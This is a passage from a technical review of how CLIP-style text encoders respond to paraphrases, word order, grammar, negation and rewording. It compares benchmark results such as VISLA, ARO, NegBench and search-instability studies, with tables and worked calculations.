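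| Starting from the true caption that is less like the look-alike | 81.7% | 52.7% |

The harder comparison is equally hard in both parts of VISLA, but text encoders do worse on the easier one when the items are spatial. For the general items, a true caption worded unlike the look-alike is usually closer to the other true caption than to the look-alike. For the spatial items, this is true only about half the time, no better than chance.

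The way the spatial captions are built probably explains this. "The cat is in the basket" has the paraphrase "The basket contains the cat", and a look-alike might be "The cat is under the basket" (an invented example). All three mention only a cat and a basket. To match the first two, an encoder has to connect "in" with "contains" and account for the swapped nouns. The general items often include an easier clue, such as an object that appears only in the look-alike. The spatial captions lack that clue, so these encoders have to rely on the relation, which they represent weakly.

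The cat and basket example also shows how a paraphrase that swaps two nouns can mislead an encoder that relies on what comes first. The original and the look-alike both begin with the cat, while the paraphrase begins with the basket. VISLA used noun swaps to search for spatial paraphrases, so many of the 640 items have this form.

Newer models still struggle with positional relations even when they also have the image. In *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026), three sizes of SigLIP 2, a 2025 model, chose correctly 52.2% to 52.7% of the time on pairs that depend on a horizontal relation, such as left and right, where guessing would give 50%.

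### Newer encoders

The models in the first table date from 2021 and 2022. In *No Hard Negatives Required*, Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) tested several later ones on SugarCrepe++ as baselines for their own training method. The scores below are for the unmodified models. The paper averages the replacement scores over objects, attributes and relations, and the swap scores over objects and attributes.

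| Text-only score (%) | Replacements | Swaps |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 60.5 | 27.4 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 62.8 | 34.7 |
| SigLIP ViT-L/16 | 64.9 | 42.1 |
| CLIPA ViT-L/14 | 74.8 | 30.8 |
| CLIPS ViT-L/14 | 66.6 | 44.3 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | 69.7 | 42.0 |
| FLAVA | 75.0 | 51.0 |

SigLIP 2 is Google's multilingual successor to SigLIP, introduced in *SigLIP 2* (2025). CLIPA and CLIPS are larger CLIP-style models, and CLIPS was trained partly on machine-written captions. The table includes FLAVA, a 2022 model, for comparison.

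All the newer models beat CLIP ViT-B/32 on both measures, and SigLIP 2 beats it by 9 points on replacements and 15 on swaps. But SigLIP 2 still scores below FLAVA on both, and it doesn't improve on LAION CLIP with the RoBERTa text encoder, also from 2022, which averages 77.6% on replacements and 41.0% on swaps in Dumpala and colleagues' tests. Greater general ability doesn't guarantee better scores on these measures either. CLIPA sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet benchmark with 79.6% accuracy, against 63.3% for CLIP ViT-B/32, but still scores at about the level of guessing on swaps.

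Averaging over the two kinds of swap can also hide a failure. Pham and colleagues report that SigLIP ViT-B/16 scores 46.4% on swapped attributes. Its average over swapped attributes and swapped objects is 34.7%, so its score on swapped objects must be about 23%, which is 3.4 standard errors below chance. That is only 3 or 4 points above CLIP ViT-B/32, so nearly all of SigLIP's advantage on swaps comes from attributes. Garg and Shani found a similar pattern when the models also had a picture. SigLIP scored 5 to 14 points higher than CLIP on changes to objects and attributes, but 1.2 points lower on swapped objects.

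Pham and colleagues report only SigLIP 2's average score over attribute and object swaps. If its two scores differ by as much as SigLIP's, its text encoder would score about 54% on attribute swaps and 30% on object swaps, which is still no better than guessing for object swaps.

A lead of less than about ten points between scores from different groups could vanish in a rerun, because separate tests of the same model sometimes give different results. *No Hard Negatives Required* and *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* report identical scores for CLIPA. For CLIPS, the second paper reports 74.2% on replacements and 51.1% on swaps, each about 7 points higher than in the first. Their replacement scores for BLIP differ by 12 points (86.0% and 73.9%). Sampling error on the 3,846 replacement items is less than a point, so it can't explain these gaps. The groups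 may have tested different released versions of a model under the same name, or prepared the captions differently.

SigLIP 2 appears to be the newest unmodified encoder with published text-only scores. More recent tests tend to include pictures. For example, *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) tested 22 contrastive models on pairs of nearly identical pictures whose captions differ by a single edit, and all 22 scored at or below chance. The text encoders may not be responsible for all of these errors, since the image encoders also had to detect a change that affected only 8% of the pixels on average.

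## Do the encoders follow word choice, word order or grammar?

VISLA's remark that these encoders struggle to tell semantics from "syntactics" suggests that they follow a sentence's form at the expense of its meaning. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words*, argue instead that many vision-language models hardly register word order. These two descriptions seem to contradict each other, because English shows much of its grammar through word order, and an encoder that ignored order could not put syntax ahead of meaning.

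Yuksekgonul and colleagues made their look-alike captions by reordering the original caption's words, while many of VISLA's keep the order and change a word or two.

### The same words in a different order

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) was the first well-known test of this kind. It has 400 items, each with two photographs and two captions that use the same words in a different order. In one item, the first picture shows a lightbulb surrounding some plants and the second shows plants surrounding a lightbulb. A model passes the caption test if it picks the right caption for both pictures, and the picture test if it picks the right picture for both captions. Guessing scores 25% on either test. CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 30.75% on the caption test and 10.5% on the picture test, while crowd workers scored 89.5% and 88.5%.

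CLIP's caption score is 2.7 standard errors above guessing, so word order has some effect on its choices. Its picture score is far below guessing, possibly because reordering the words barely moves the caption's vector. A caption with vector C matches the first picture better if C·(I₀ − I₁) is positive and the second if it is negative, where I₀ and I₁ are the picture vectors. To pass, CLIP needs opposite signs for the two captions. If their vectors are nearly the same, the signs usually match and both captions select the same picture.

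CLIP picked the right captions for 21 of 26 items (81%) in which the swap changes both objects and relations, such as "presenting the watch" and "watching the present". People did about as well (77%). On the ordinary swaps, CLIP scored 35% when objects changed places and 23% when relations did. Many of the 26 swaps move pieces of words, so the two captions contain different words. The sample is small and its captions are among the shortest in the set, but the contrast suggests that CLIP distinguishes captions much more readily when their words differ than when only the word order does.

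Yuksekgonul and colleagues designed ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order) as a larger test with fewer other difficulties. It has 23,937 cases that swap the two nouns around a relation, as in "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Another 28,748 swap two attributes, turning a crouched cat and an open door into an open cat and a crouched door. For each picture, the model chooses between the true caption and the swapped one, so guessing scores 50%. CLIP averaged 59% on relations and 62% on attributes. Nearly two thirds of the relation cases involve "to the left of" or "to the right of", and CLIP scored 49% on each of these two relations.

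A third part of ARO shows that CLIP doesn't ignore word order entirely. For each picture, the model chooses between the original caption and four scrambled versions of it. For example, "remarkable scene with a blue ball behind a green chair" becomes "scene with remarkable a ball blue a green behind chair". An encoder that ignored order would give all five captions the same vector, so it could do no better than the 20% expected by chance. CLIP chose the original 46% of the time for captions from COCO and 59.5% for those from Flickr30k, another collection of captioned photographs. FLAVA chose it only 3.9% of the time on COCO, so it must also be sensitive to order, though not in a way that helps it pick the right caption. CLIP may prefer the originals more for their familiar wording than because it understands them, since few captions on the web are as garbled as the scrambled ones.

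All these tests include a picture, so some of the errors may come from the image encoder or from the match between the two encoders. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh's *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) supports this possibility. CLIP chose the true caption over one with swapped attributes only 50% to 56% of the time, which is close to chance, although a simple classifier could recover from the caption's vector alone which attribute belonged to which object. The vector therefore contains information about word order, but that information has little effect on its cosine similarity with the image.

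### Why VISLA's two comparisons differ so much

VISLA's text-only test has no such problem, but its lopsided result for CLIP ViT-B/32 is easy to read backwards because Dumpala and colleagues label each figure by the caption that should rank above the look-alike, not by the query, the caption they start from.

Here P₁ is the true caption worded more like the look-alike N, and P₂ is the other. On the general items, the comparisons work as follows:

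1. P₂ is the query. The encoder should place P₁ closer to it than N. P₂ shares relatively few words with N, and CLIP passes 81.7% of the time.
2. P₁ is the query. The encoder should place P₂ closer to it than N. P₁ shares many words with N, and CLIP passes 35.5% of the time.

Both comparisons use the same cosine between the two true captions and differ only in whether it must exceed cos(P₂, N) or cos(P₁, N).

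The tractor captions show what happens when a system only counts words. P₁ is "A tractor and two boats beside the water", P₂ is "Couple of boats and a tractor located next to the water", and N is "A tractor and two boats far from the water". The system scores two captions by dividing the number of distinct words they share by the number of distinct words that appear in either.

| Pair | Shared words | Score |
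|---|---|---|
| P₁ and P₂ (both true) | 6 of 13 | 0.46 |
| P₂ and N | 6 of 14 | 0.43 |
| P₁ and N | 7 of 10 | 0.70 |

With P₂ as the query, P₁ scores 0.46 and N scores 0.43, so the counter passes. With P₁ as the query, N scores 0.70 and P₂ scores 0.46, so the counter fails. The counter passes the easier comparison without using the meaning of "far from", so CLIP's 81.7% is weak evidence that its encoder follows meaning.

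The percentages imply that, of the 973 items, CLIP passes both comparisons on 337, only the easier one on 458, only the harder one on 8, and neither on 170. In nearly half the items, the two true captions are closer to each other than P₂ is to the look-alike, but P₁ is closer to the look-alike than to P₂.

Some gap between the two pass rates is normal. All-MiniLM-L6, a small sentence encoder, passes 93.2% and 60.1%, and even an encoder built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama model passes 95.9% and 79.3%. CLIP's gap of 46 percentage points is wider than either. But the gap almost disappears when the query is the picture, which has no words to share with a caption. CLIP then ranks P₁ above N 68.9% of the time and P₂ above N 67.6%. Dumpala and colleagues don't state whether they ordered the captions the same way for that experiment, but P₁ would usually be the original caption either way, because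 the look-alike is an edited copy of it. The comparison suggests that shared wording between query and look-alike is the main cause of CLIP's failures.

### How much grammar the encoders hold

Sentences that differ by one word usually have the same grammatical structure. *Seeing Syntax* (Dumpala, Arps and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the encoders represent this structure internally. It used dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on and label the link. In "A cat chases a dog", "cat" and "dog" both depend on "chases", "cat" as its subject and "dog" as its object.

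The method, called probing, freezes the encoder and trains a small model, the probe, to predict the tree from the encoder's vectors for the individual words. The probe has two linear maps. One predicts each word's label. The other, B, maps the word vectors h into a smaller space where the distance |Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ| should equal the number of links between words i and j, which is two for "cat" and "dog". The probe was trained on 10,800 English sentences, and its score is the percentage of words in new sentences for which it predicts both the right parent and label. Linear maps can compute little on their own, so a high score means that the grammar is easy to read from the vectors.

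| Grammar score (%) | Before the first layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 33.0 | 26.3 | 17.3 |
| FLAVA | 32.3 | 60.8 | 48.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 34.5 | 64.4 | 53.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 35.4 | 62.4 | 50.0 |
| Sentence encoder from RoBERTa-large | 35.4 | 58.2 | 20.0 |

RoBERTa learned from text alone, by filling in hidden words. All the models start with about the same score, because before the first layer a word's vector doesn't depend on its neighbours. RoBERTa and FLAVA then build up grammatical information, while CLIP's score falls from layer to layer. Training CLIP on five times as many captions left its last-layer score almost unchanged, at 17.5%, and larger CLIP models did no better.

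CLIP has particular trouble with who does what. At the middle layer, the probe finds the right parent for 40% of subjects and 44% of objects in CLIP, against 79% and 89% in RoBERTa-base. It labels words such as "the" almost perfectly (95%), but it can do that from the word alone. The probe was also tested on nonsense sentences with normal grammar, to check that it wasn't guessing from words that often occur together. Scores fell only slightly, from 17.3% to 14.8% for CLIP and from 53.7% to 48.8% for RoBERTa-base.

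CLIP may score low partly because each of its tokens draws only on earlier tokens. The state of "the" can't reflect the noun after it, and the probe attaches just 18% of such words correctly. RoBERTa's tokens draw on both earlier and later ones. But this difference can't be the whole explanation, because two CLIP models whose text encoders also use context in both directions score only 15.7% and 14.6% at the last layer. Their middle layers score 36% and 40%, higher than CLIP's.

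An encoder can score low at the last layer without confusing meaning with wording. The sentence encoder made from RoBERTa-large falls to 20.0% there, close to CLIP, yet sentence encoders of that kind pass 71% to 72% of VISLA's general items, about twice CLIP's rate. An encoder that has to produce one vector per sentence may use grammar in its middle layers and then discard it from the word vectors. The sentence encoder has plenty of grammar in its middle layers, whereas CLIP has little at any layer. The probe reads each word's state, while CLIP builds a caption's vector from the end marker alone, so the probe and VISLA results aren't exactly comparable. Still, an encoder with so little grammar in its word vectors is unlikely to weigh syntax over meaning.

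### Small words that reverse the meaning

Adding "not", "no" or "without" to a caption changes its meaning but leaves nearly all its words in place. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduces NegBench, a negation benchmark with 79,000 examples from photographs, videos and chest X-rays. For each picture, the team listed things it shows and things that are missing but would be plausible there. A language model proposed the missing things, and an object detector checked that they were absent where a collection had no labels to confirm it. The team used templates to put both kinds into captions, then had Llama 3.1 reword the captions to sound natural.

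In the retrieval task, the team added a statement such as "There is no x in the image" to a caption and used it to search for the picture. CLIP put the right picture in its top five for 54.8% of the plain COCO captions and 48.0% of the captions with negation. An encoder that ignored the added statement would have scored the same on both, so the drop suggests that naming the missing object leads CLIP to pictures that contain it. But a query can still find its picture through its other words, and Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues argue in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) that retrieval scores can't reliably show whether a model understands negation.

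The multiple-choice task, in which only one of four descriptions of a picture is true, is harder to pass that way. CLIP averaged 39% on COCO pictures, the best result among the five CLIP models tested, compared with 25% for guessing. On VOC2007, another photograph collection, CLIP answered 82% of questions correctly when the true description was affirmative ("This image includes a dog") but only 3% when it was negative.

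A score of 3% is far worse than guessing, and a model that ignored the word "not" would produce it. Suppose the picture shows a dog and no cat. The true answer is "This image does not include a cat", and one of the wrong answers is "This image does not include a dog". Without "not", the wrong answer matches the picture better, because it mentions a dog and the true answer mentions a cat. Alhamoud and colleagues found that most models often choose descriptions that deny something plainly in the picture. Larger CLIP models did no better, nor did two more recent models, SigLIP and AIMV2.

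They also compared captions without pictures, writing 24 affirmative and 24 negated captions for each object and plotting the vectors in two dimensions. CLIP's vectors for the two sets overlapped, while a sentence encoder's separated cleanly, with the object along one direction and negation along another. *Not Just What's There* (2026) reports a similar pattern in CLIP: "there is a woman" and "there is not a woman" lie close together, and captions about different things form separate groups. But two-dimensional plots discard most of the 512 dimensions, so an overlap in a plot doesn't prove that the vectors are the same.

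Some information about negation does survive in the text encoder. *How and where does CLIP process negation?* (2024) found attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in the encoder's fourth layer that appear to pass this information from the negating word to later positions. The paper also cautions against relying too heavily on scores from VALSE, an older benchmark, because CLIP does better there when captions are short and the subject is large in the picture. Sammani and colleagues found a direction in CLIP's embedding space associated with negation, and moving vectors along it made CLIP respond better to negated queries without retraining. The word "not" therefore changes the vector, but too little to change most comparisons.

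Words for position show a similar but weaker pattern. ARO swaps the nouns around each relation word and reports a score for each. CLIP scored 64% on "under", 56% on "below", 48% on "above" and 43% on "on top of", where guessing would score 50%. Each score comes from 132 to 269 cases, so a gap of six or seven points from 50% could be chance, but the 64% for "under" probably isn't.

In a text-only test, antonyms are another way wording can mislead an encoder. "The cat is under the table" and "the table is above the cat" mean the same thing, while "the cat is above the table" is worded much like both but means the opposite.

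| Pair | Relation word | Order of the nouns |
|---|---|---|
| "cat under table" and "table above cat" (same meaning) | different | different |
| "cat under table" and "cat above table" | different | same |
| "table above cat" and "cat above table" | same | different |

The two true captions have the same meaning but differ in both respects, while the look-alike differs from each of them in only one. An encoder that responds to both changes but only adds their effects will place the two true captions furthest apart.

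VISLA's spatial items, many of which swap the two nouns, fit this pattern. CLIP's pass rates imply that it fails both comparisons on 267 of the 640 items (42%), meaning that the two true captions are the least similar of the three pairs. If the three cosines were in random order, this would be expected on one third of the items, and 42% is 4.5 standard errors above that.

### Do the encoders mainly follow content words?

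Content words are the nouns, verbs and adjectives that name things, actions and qualities. If the encoders mainly followed these words, and gave little weight to their order or to small words such as "not" and "under", that would explain why they look indifferent to word order in ARO and attached to form in VISLA. Swapping two nouns keeps the content words the same, so it would barely move the sentence's vector. A paraphrase often replaces some of the content words, so it would move the vector further.

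The encoders might instead follow a sentence's grammatical pattern. This would also explain the failures on swaps, since "a yellow cat on a green blanket" and "a green cat on a yellow blanket" have the same pattern. The two explanations predict different results when the look-alike replaces an object. Changing "potatoes" to "squash" changes a content word but not the grammar, while the paraphrase keeps the potatoes and changes the grammar, so an encoder that followed grammar would choose the look-alike. CLIP passes 83.7% of these items, which favours the content-word explanation, as does the low grammar score in *Seeing Syntax*.

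The same idea fits the near-human score on "presenting the watch", where reordering produces new content words, and the 3% on negated descriptions, where the object's name outweighs the "not" before it. It also fits the gap between replaced objects and replaced relations, although some relations, such as "sitting on", contain a content word too. The paraphrase half of the idea lacks a direct test, because SugarCrepe++ has no paraphrases that keep nearly all of the original's wording.

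Content words alone explain the spatial items less well. The three captions in each item usually share the same content words, so an encoder that used only those words would place them almost equally close together, and the two true captions would be the least similar pair about a third of the time. They are the least similar pair 42% of the time, so word order and small words do have an effect, and in these items it works against the right answer.

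Position in the caption matters too. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* took the first two sentences of long captions, about 47 tokens on average and well within CLIP's limit, and added one to five copies of "This is a photo." in front. The added sentence carries almost no information, yet CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2 all became less accurate at finding the matching picture. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) moved segments of long captions around in Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP for longer texts, and found that each segment worked best at the beginning, regardless of its original position. Both experiments involved pictures, and their captions were much longer than VISLA's. If the effect holds for short captions, a paraphrase that starts with the basket instead of the cat would lose some similarity to the original for that reason alone.

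The content-word explanation also predicts that changing punctuation or capital letters will have almost no effect, because the content words and their order stay the same. But Tran and Rossetto found that minor variations in a query can reorder the best matches, which suggests that the encoders are less stable than this.

The evidence best supports the view that CLIP's text encoder responds mainly to the things and qualities a caption names, gives extra weight to what comes first, and responds only weakly to the words and word order that relate those things to one another. "Syntax over semantics" is therefore the wrong description, because the encoder encodes little grammar and often fails to register a change in who does what to whom, the part of syntax that matters most for meaning. "Bag of words" is closer but too strong, because scrambling a caption does change its score. It also overstates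 the encoder's sensitivity to words like "not", which a true bag of words would count like any other.

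## How much does rewording change search results and matching scores?

An image search shows users a list of pictures ranked by their cosine similarity to the query. In November 2025, Tran and Rossetto found that rewording a query reshuffles much of this list. This is compatible with *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (Lee, 2025), which found in the same month that rewording a caption usually changes its score with a picture by less than 0.01.

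### Reworded video searches

Tran and Rossetto took 190 queries from TRECVID, a long-running evaluation of video search, and used them to search about a million still frames from web videos. Seven variants of CLIP ranked the frames, first for the original query and then for edited versions of it. The edits fell into three classes:

- Lexical edits changed the case or punctuation or introduced a typing error.
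- Syntactic edits cut the query down to its keywords or its nouns and adjectives, and sometimes shuffled the words that were left.
- Semantic edits replaced words with synonyms or paraphrased the query. Despite the name, they were meant to keep its meaning.

To compare two rankings, the study used rank-biased overlap. At each depth k, it takes the share of pictures that the top k of both lists have in common, then averages these shares with weights that shrink as k grows. The standard formula is:

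$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} p^{\,k-1}\,\frac{|A_k \cap B_k|}{k}$$

A_k and B_k are the top k pictures for the original and edited queries, and p sets how quickly the weights shrink. Instability is 1 − RBO, with p = 0.99. It is 0 when the rankings are identical and 1 when they share no pictures.

Suppose a query returns pictures A, B, C and D, and a reworded version returns B, A, E and C.

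| Depth | Original | Reworded | In both lists so far | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | none | 0 |
| 2 | B | A | A, B | 1 |
| 3 | C | E | A, B | 0.67 |
| 4 | D | C | A, B, C | 0.75 |

The weights are 1, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, so the weighted average is 0.60 and the instability is 0.40. (In a list this short, the weights have to be divided by their sum. In a very long one, the factor 1 − p does this.)

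With p = 0.99, the first ten results carry about 27% of the weight and the first hundred about 85%, so the measured instability mostly reflects results that few people scroll down to. The study also plotted the overlap among the top ten results and found substantial differences there too.

A regression across models and edits put baseline instability at 0.568. This may be the value for one reference model and class of edit rather than an average over all of them, so it is best read as a rough typical level. With the standard formula, it would mean that the two lists share about 43% of their pictures, averaged over depth. The paper's formula instead divides by both k and the number of distinct pictures in the two lists. Under that formula, even two identical rankings would have an instability of 0.95, so it can't have produced the result. If the calculation left out the division by k, 0.568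 would correspond to lists that share about 60% of their pictures.

Synonyms and paraphrases changed the search results a great deal, with very little overlap between the old and new rankings. Cutting a query down to keywords or nouns also changed the results considerably. Shuffling the words had a smaller effect, which Tran and Rossetto interpret as bag-of-words behaviour. But they shuffled only queries they had already cut down, because shuffling a full sentence would destroy its grammar. Their result therefore shows that removing words from a query matters more than reordering the remaining keywords, but it doesn't show how much word order matters in a full sentence.

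Lexical edits changed the rankings least, but they still had some effect. Most of the models ignore case, so changing it had no effect on them. Adding a full stop changed the results, although it adds no information about what to search for.

Three models were more stable than the rest. One had extra training on misspelt text, one was trained on captions in many languages, and one, EVA02-L14, uses a large language model as its text encoder. EVA02-L14 performed best on paraphrases but poorly on queries cut down to keywords.

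The paper doesn't describe how the paraphrases were made or whether anyone checked them, so some may have changed the meaning. Instability also measures how much the results change, not how good they are. Among a million video frames, many can fit a query equally well, so two quite different lists can both be good.

### Does a full stop cause an overreaction?

A large edit moves the query's vector further than a small one, so it should change the ranking more. Tran and Rossetto wanted to find edits that change the ranking more than their effect on the vector would suggest, and defined a brittleness index:

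$$\text{brittleness} = \log\left(\frac{\text{instability} \times \text{average distance between different queries}}{\text{distance between the original and edited query}}\right)$$

Distance here is one minus the cosine similarity. The average distance between different queries adjusts for how closely each model packs its vectors.

For example, suppose different queries lie 0.5 apart on average. A paraphrase at distance 0.10 with an instability of 0.40 has a brittleness of log(0.40 × 0.5 / 0.10) = log 2, or 0.69. A full stop at distance 0.005 with an instability of 0.10 has a brittleness of log 10, or 2.30. The paraphrase changes the ranking four times as much, but the full stop has the higher brittleness because it barely moves the vector.

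Tran and Rossetto found the same pattern in their real data, where brittleness was highest for lexical edits. They concluded that CLIP is too sensitive to trivial changes.

Part of this pattern, however, follows from the geometry and would appear in any encoder. If an edit turns the query's vector through a small angle θ (in radians), the cosine distance is about θ²/2, but the score with a picture can change by as much as θ. A 20-degree turn gives a distance of 0.060 and can change a score by up to 0.35, while a 2-degree turn gives a distance of 0.0006 and can change a score by up to 0.035. The smaller turn reduces the distance a hundredfold but the possible change in score only tenfold. If the ranking changes in proportion to the scores, the smaller edit's ratio of instability to distance will be ten times as high, and its brittleness 2.3 higher, without any overreaction.

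The multilingual model was one of the most stable but also scored as markedly brittle, possibly because its vectors moved very little. The index would be fairer if it divided by the angle instead of the cosine distance. The finding that a full stop can reorder search results doesn't depend on the index.

### How far a score moves

Lee's benchmark, Language-Guided Invariance Probing, keeps the picture fixed and changes only the caption. It uses 40,000 pictures from COCO, each with five captions written by people. A program used rules to generate up to six paraphrases of each caption. Most of the rules add a phrase such as "a photo of" or "this image shows". Others, which Lee calls advanced, put the caption into the passive, replace words with synonyms or move phrases around.

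The program also made false captions by replacing one word. It searched each caption for words from lists of 11 objects, 11 colours and five numbers, and replaced the first match with another word from the same list. For example, "a brown dog laying on the ground" could become "a brown person laying on the ground". Many captions contain none of the listed words, so this gave only 80,632 false captions per model, compared with about 1.2 million paraphrases. The program doesn't check the sense of a word, so it would treat the fruit "orange" as a colour.

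Let s(I, c) be the cosine between picture I and its original caption c, let c′ be a paraphrase, and let c† be a false caption. The benchmark reports three figures:

$$\text{invariance error} = \text{average of } |s(I,c) - s(I,c')|$$

$$\text{sensitivity gap} = \text{average of } \big(s(I,c) - s(I,c^{\dagger})\big)$$

$$\text{positive rate} = \text{share of false captions with } s(I,c) > s(I,c^{\dagger})$$

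A good encoder would have a low invariance error, a large gap and a positive rate near 100%. Guessing would give a positive rate of 50%.

| Model | Invariance error | Sensitivity gap | Positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 86.6% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.009 | 0.027 | 87.3% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.008 | 0.046 | 89.8% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 90.8% |
| EVA02-CLIP L/14 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 89.6% |
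| SigLIP base, 224-pixel pictures | 0.055 | −0.017 | 47.4% |
| SigLIP base, 384-pixel pictures | 0.058 | −0.021 | 46.4% |
| SigLIP large | 0.013 | 0.002 | 53.8% |
| SigLIP 2 base | 0.041 | 0.008 | 64.9% |

Cosines span a wider range in some models than in others, so an error of 0.008 matters more in some than in others. Dividing the gap by the error accounts for this. The ratio is about 3 for the two original CLIP models and between 5 and 6 for OpenCLIP and EVA02-CLIP, so the later CLIP-style models separate false captions from reworded ones more clearly.

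For CLIP ViT-B/16, the advanced paraphrases alone moved the score by about 0.009 on average. A wrong object lowered it by 0.037, a wrong colour by 0.015 and a wrong number by 0.004. The paraphrase figure can't be compared directly with the other three, because it averages the sizes of the changes regardless of direction, while the others let rises and falls cancel. If one wrong number lowers a score by 0.020 and another raises it by 0.012, the average drop is 0.004 but the average size of the change is 0.016.

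The last column below gives estimates of the missing sizes, calculated from the positive rates by assuming that the changes for each kind of edit follow a bell curve.

| False edit (CLIP ViT-B/16) | Average drop, signed | Original scores higher | Estimated average size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | 0.037 | 95.5% | 0.038 |
| Wrong colour | 0.015 | 82.7% | 0.018 |
| Wrong number | 0.004 | 66.5% | 0.008 |

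On this estimate, a wrong number changes the score about as much as a paraphrase does, a wrong colour about twice as much, and a wrong object about four times as much. A harmless rewording could therefore move a caption across a filter's fixed cut-off about as easily as a change from two people to five, although the wrong number lowers the score more often than it raises it.

The benchmark never compares a paraphrase directly with a false caption, as the image-text test in SugarCrepe++ does. It also tests only mild rewording, because its rules keep most of the original words. The paraphrases Dumpala and colleagues used change much more.

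### Does SigLIP really rank at chance?

The SigLIP results are very different. The base model preferred a false caption to the true one more than half the time, even when the false caption named the wrong object (the positive rate was 46.6%). Lee interprets this as a weakness of the SigLIP family that standard benchmarks miss, and suggests that the models rely more on language habits than on the picture.

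Other tests of SigLIP contradict this. Pham and colleagues tested SigLIP ViT-B/16 on SugarCrepe, which also uses COCO pictures. The model picked the true caption 95.3% of the time when the false one named a wrong object and 86.7% when the false one gave a wrong attribute. In their COCO search test, it put the right match in its top five more often than CLIP ViT-B/16 did (78.9% against 67.6%). Delisle and Perona found that SigLIP ViT-B/16 beat CLIP ViT-B/32 on nine of ten benchmarks, including SugarCrepe (81.3% against 78.6%) and the image-text test of SugarCrepe++ (70.3% against 65.5%). SigLIP 2 scored higher than both models on these two tests, at 84.1% and 75.4%.

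A difference in how hard the false captions are can't easily explain a fall from 95.3% to 46.6%. If anything, Lee's should be easier to reject than SugarCrepe's, because the program chose the wrong object at random, while SugarCrepe's are meant to be sensible alternatives.

A more likely explanation is how Lee prepared the captions. SigLIP trained on captions padded to 64 tokens, with filler tokens after the words. Lee prepared SigLIP's inputs with a Hugging Face software library, whose *SigLIP* documentation tells users to pad to the maximum length "because that is how the model was trained". SigLIP takes a caption's vector from the last position in the sequence, which is always position 64 with full padding. Without it, the last position might be the twelfth for one caption and the sixteenth for another, and the model never learned to summarise a caption at those positions.

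This would account for several features of the results. Wrapping a caption in "this image shows" makes it longer, so the vector would come from a different position, and the score could jump even though the meaning is the same. That fits an invariance error six to seven times CLIP's. The original and false captions would both have unreliable vectors, which fits a positive rate near 50%. (The rate needn't be exactly 50%, because a badly read vector can still lean consistently towards certain words.)

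The example scores also look wrong. SigLIP gave the true caption "A cat sits on top of a computer" a cosine of −0.116 with its picture, and the true captions in the other three examples also scored below zero. SigLIP's loss adds a negative bias to the scaled cosine, so a pair needs a clearly positive cosine to count as a match. If SigLIP usually scored true captions this low, it could not search COCO as well as it does.

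Lee doesn't state which padding setting the tests used, so the explanation is probable but unproven. Rerunning the SigLIP models with full padding would show whether it is correct. Until then, the SigLIP rows are poor evidence about the models. Missing padding wouldn't affect the CLIP rows in the same way, because CLIP takes its vector from the end marker, wherever that falls in the sequence.

### Why tiny changes in score can reorder a list

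A score change of 0.009 can move a picture many places in a large collection's search results, because many pictures have almost the same score. For example, if the scores of a million pictures for one query follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03 (an invented figure), the picture in 100th place scores only about 0.0007 more than the picture in 110th. If a rewording changes only the 100th picture's score, a rise of 0.009 moves it to about 29th place and a fall of 0.009 moves it to about 314th.

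Rewording a caption changes the ranking of pictures only if it changes some pictures' scores more than others. A rewording that raised every picture's score by 0.009 would leave the ranking as it was. We can't tell from Lee's figures how much of the change is uniform in this way, because each caption is scored only against its own picture. But if the changes vary from picture to picture by anything like 0.009, most of the list will move, so small changes in score can produce large changes in ranking.

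The best match often leads by a wider margin than the results below it. If the top picture scores 0.05 above the next one, changes of 0.009 won't dislodge it, even if the order below it changes. Rewording can therefore move most of a search's results while reducing its accuracy only a little. *OmniRetriever* (2026) reports that, for a model that matches text with video and sound, replacing the captions with paraphrases lowered the share of searches with the right item in first place by about 1.5 to 2 percentage points. That model is much larger than CLIP's text encoder and works with different material, so the figure is only a rough guide.

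More detailed captions seem to make search less sensitive to changes in wording. In *Assessing Brittleness of Image-Text Retrieval Benchmarks from Vision-Language Models Perspective* (2024), Hendriksen, Zhang and colleagues edited search captions from COCO and Flickr30k by substituting synonyms, introducing typing errors, shuffling words and adding empty phrases such as "and true is true". The edits generally lowered the accuracy of all four models they tested, including CLIP, but lowered it less when the captions were more detailed, because a detailed caption gives the model other words to use when one changes.

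Hendriksen and colleagues concluded that the benchmarks were at fault, because the relative losses were similar across models and datasets. But a weakness shared by the models could equally explain the similar losses, since all four learned by matching pictures with captions.

### Several phrasings of the same request

The largest recent test of rewording in image search is *PinPoint*, from Pinterest (Mahadev, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). It has 7,635 queries that each combine one or two pictures with an instruction, such as a photograph of a shirt with "change the shirt to blue". Language models wrote six paraphrases of each instruction and people checked them, so the wording is better controlled than in Tran and Rossetto's study. Each system searches 109,601 pictures.

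The accuracy measure, mAP@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a system puts relevant pictures near the top of its first ten results. For each query, Mahadev and colleagues subtracted the lowest score among the six phrasings from the highest, then averaged these ranges over all queries.

| System | mAP@10 | Range over six phrasings | Range divided by mAP@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta CLIP 2, picture only | 0.017 | 0.037 | 2.2 |
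| Meta CLIP 2, picture and text | 0.044 | 0.114 | 2.6 |
| MMRet-CLIP-L | 0.178 | 0.188 | 1.1 |
| MMRet-MLLM-S1 | 0.224 | 0.162 | 0.7 |
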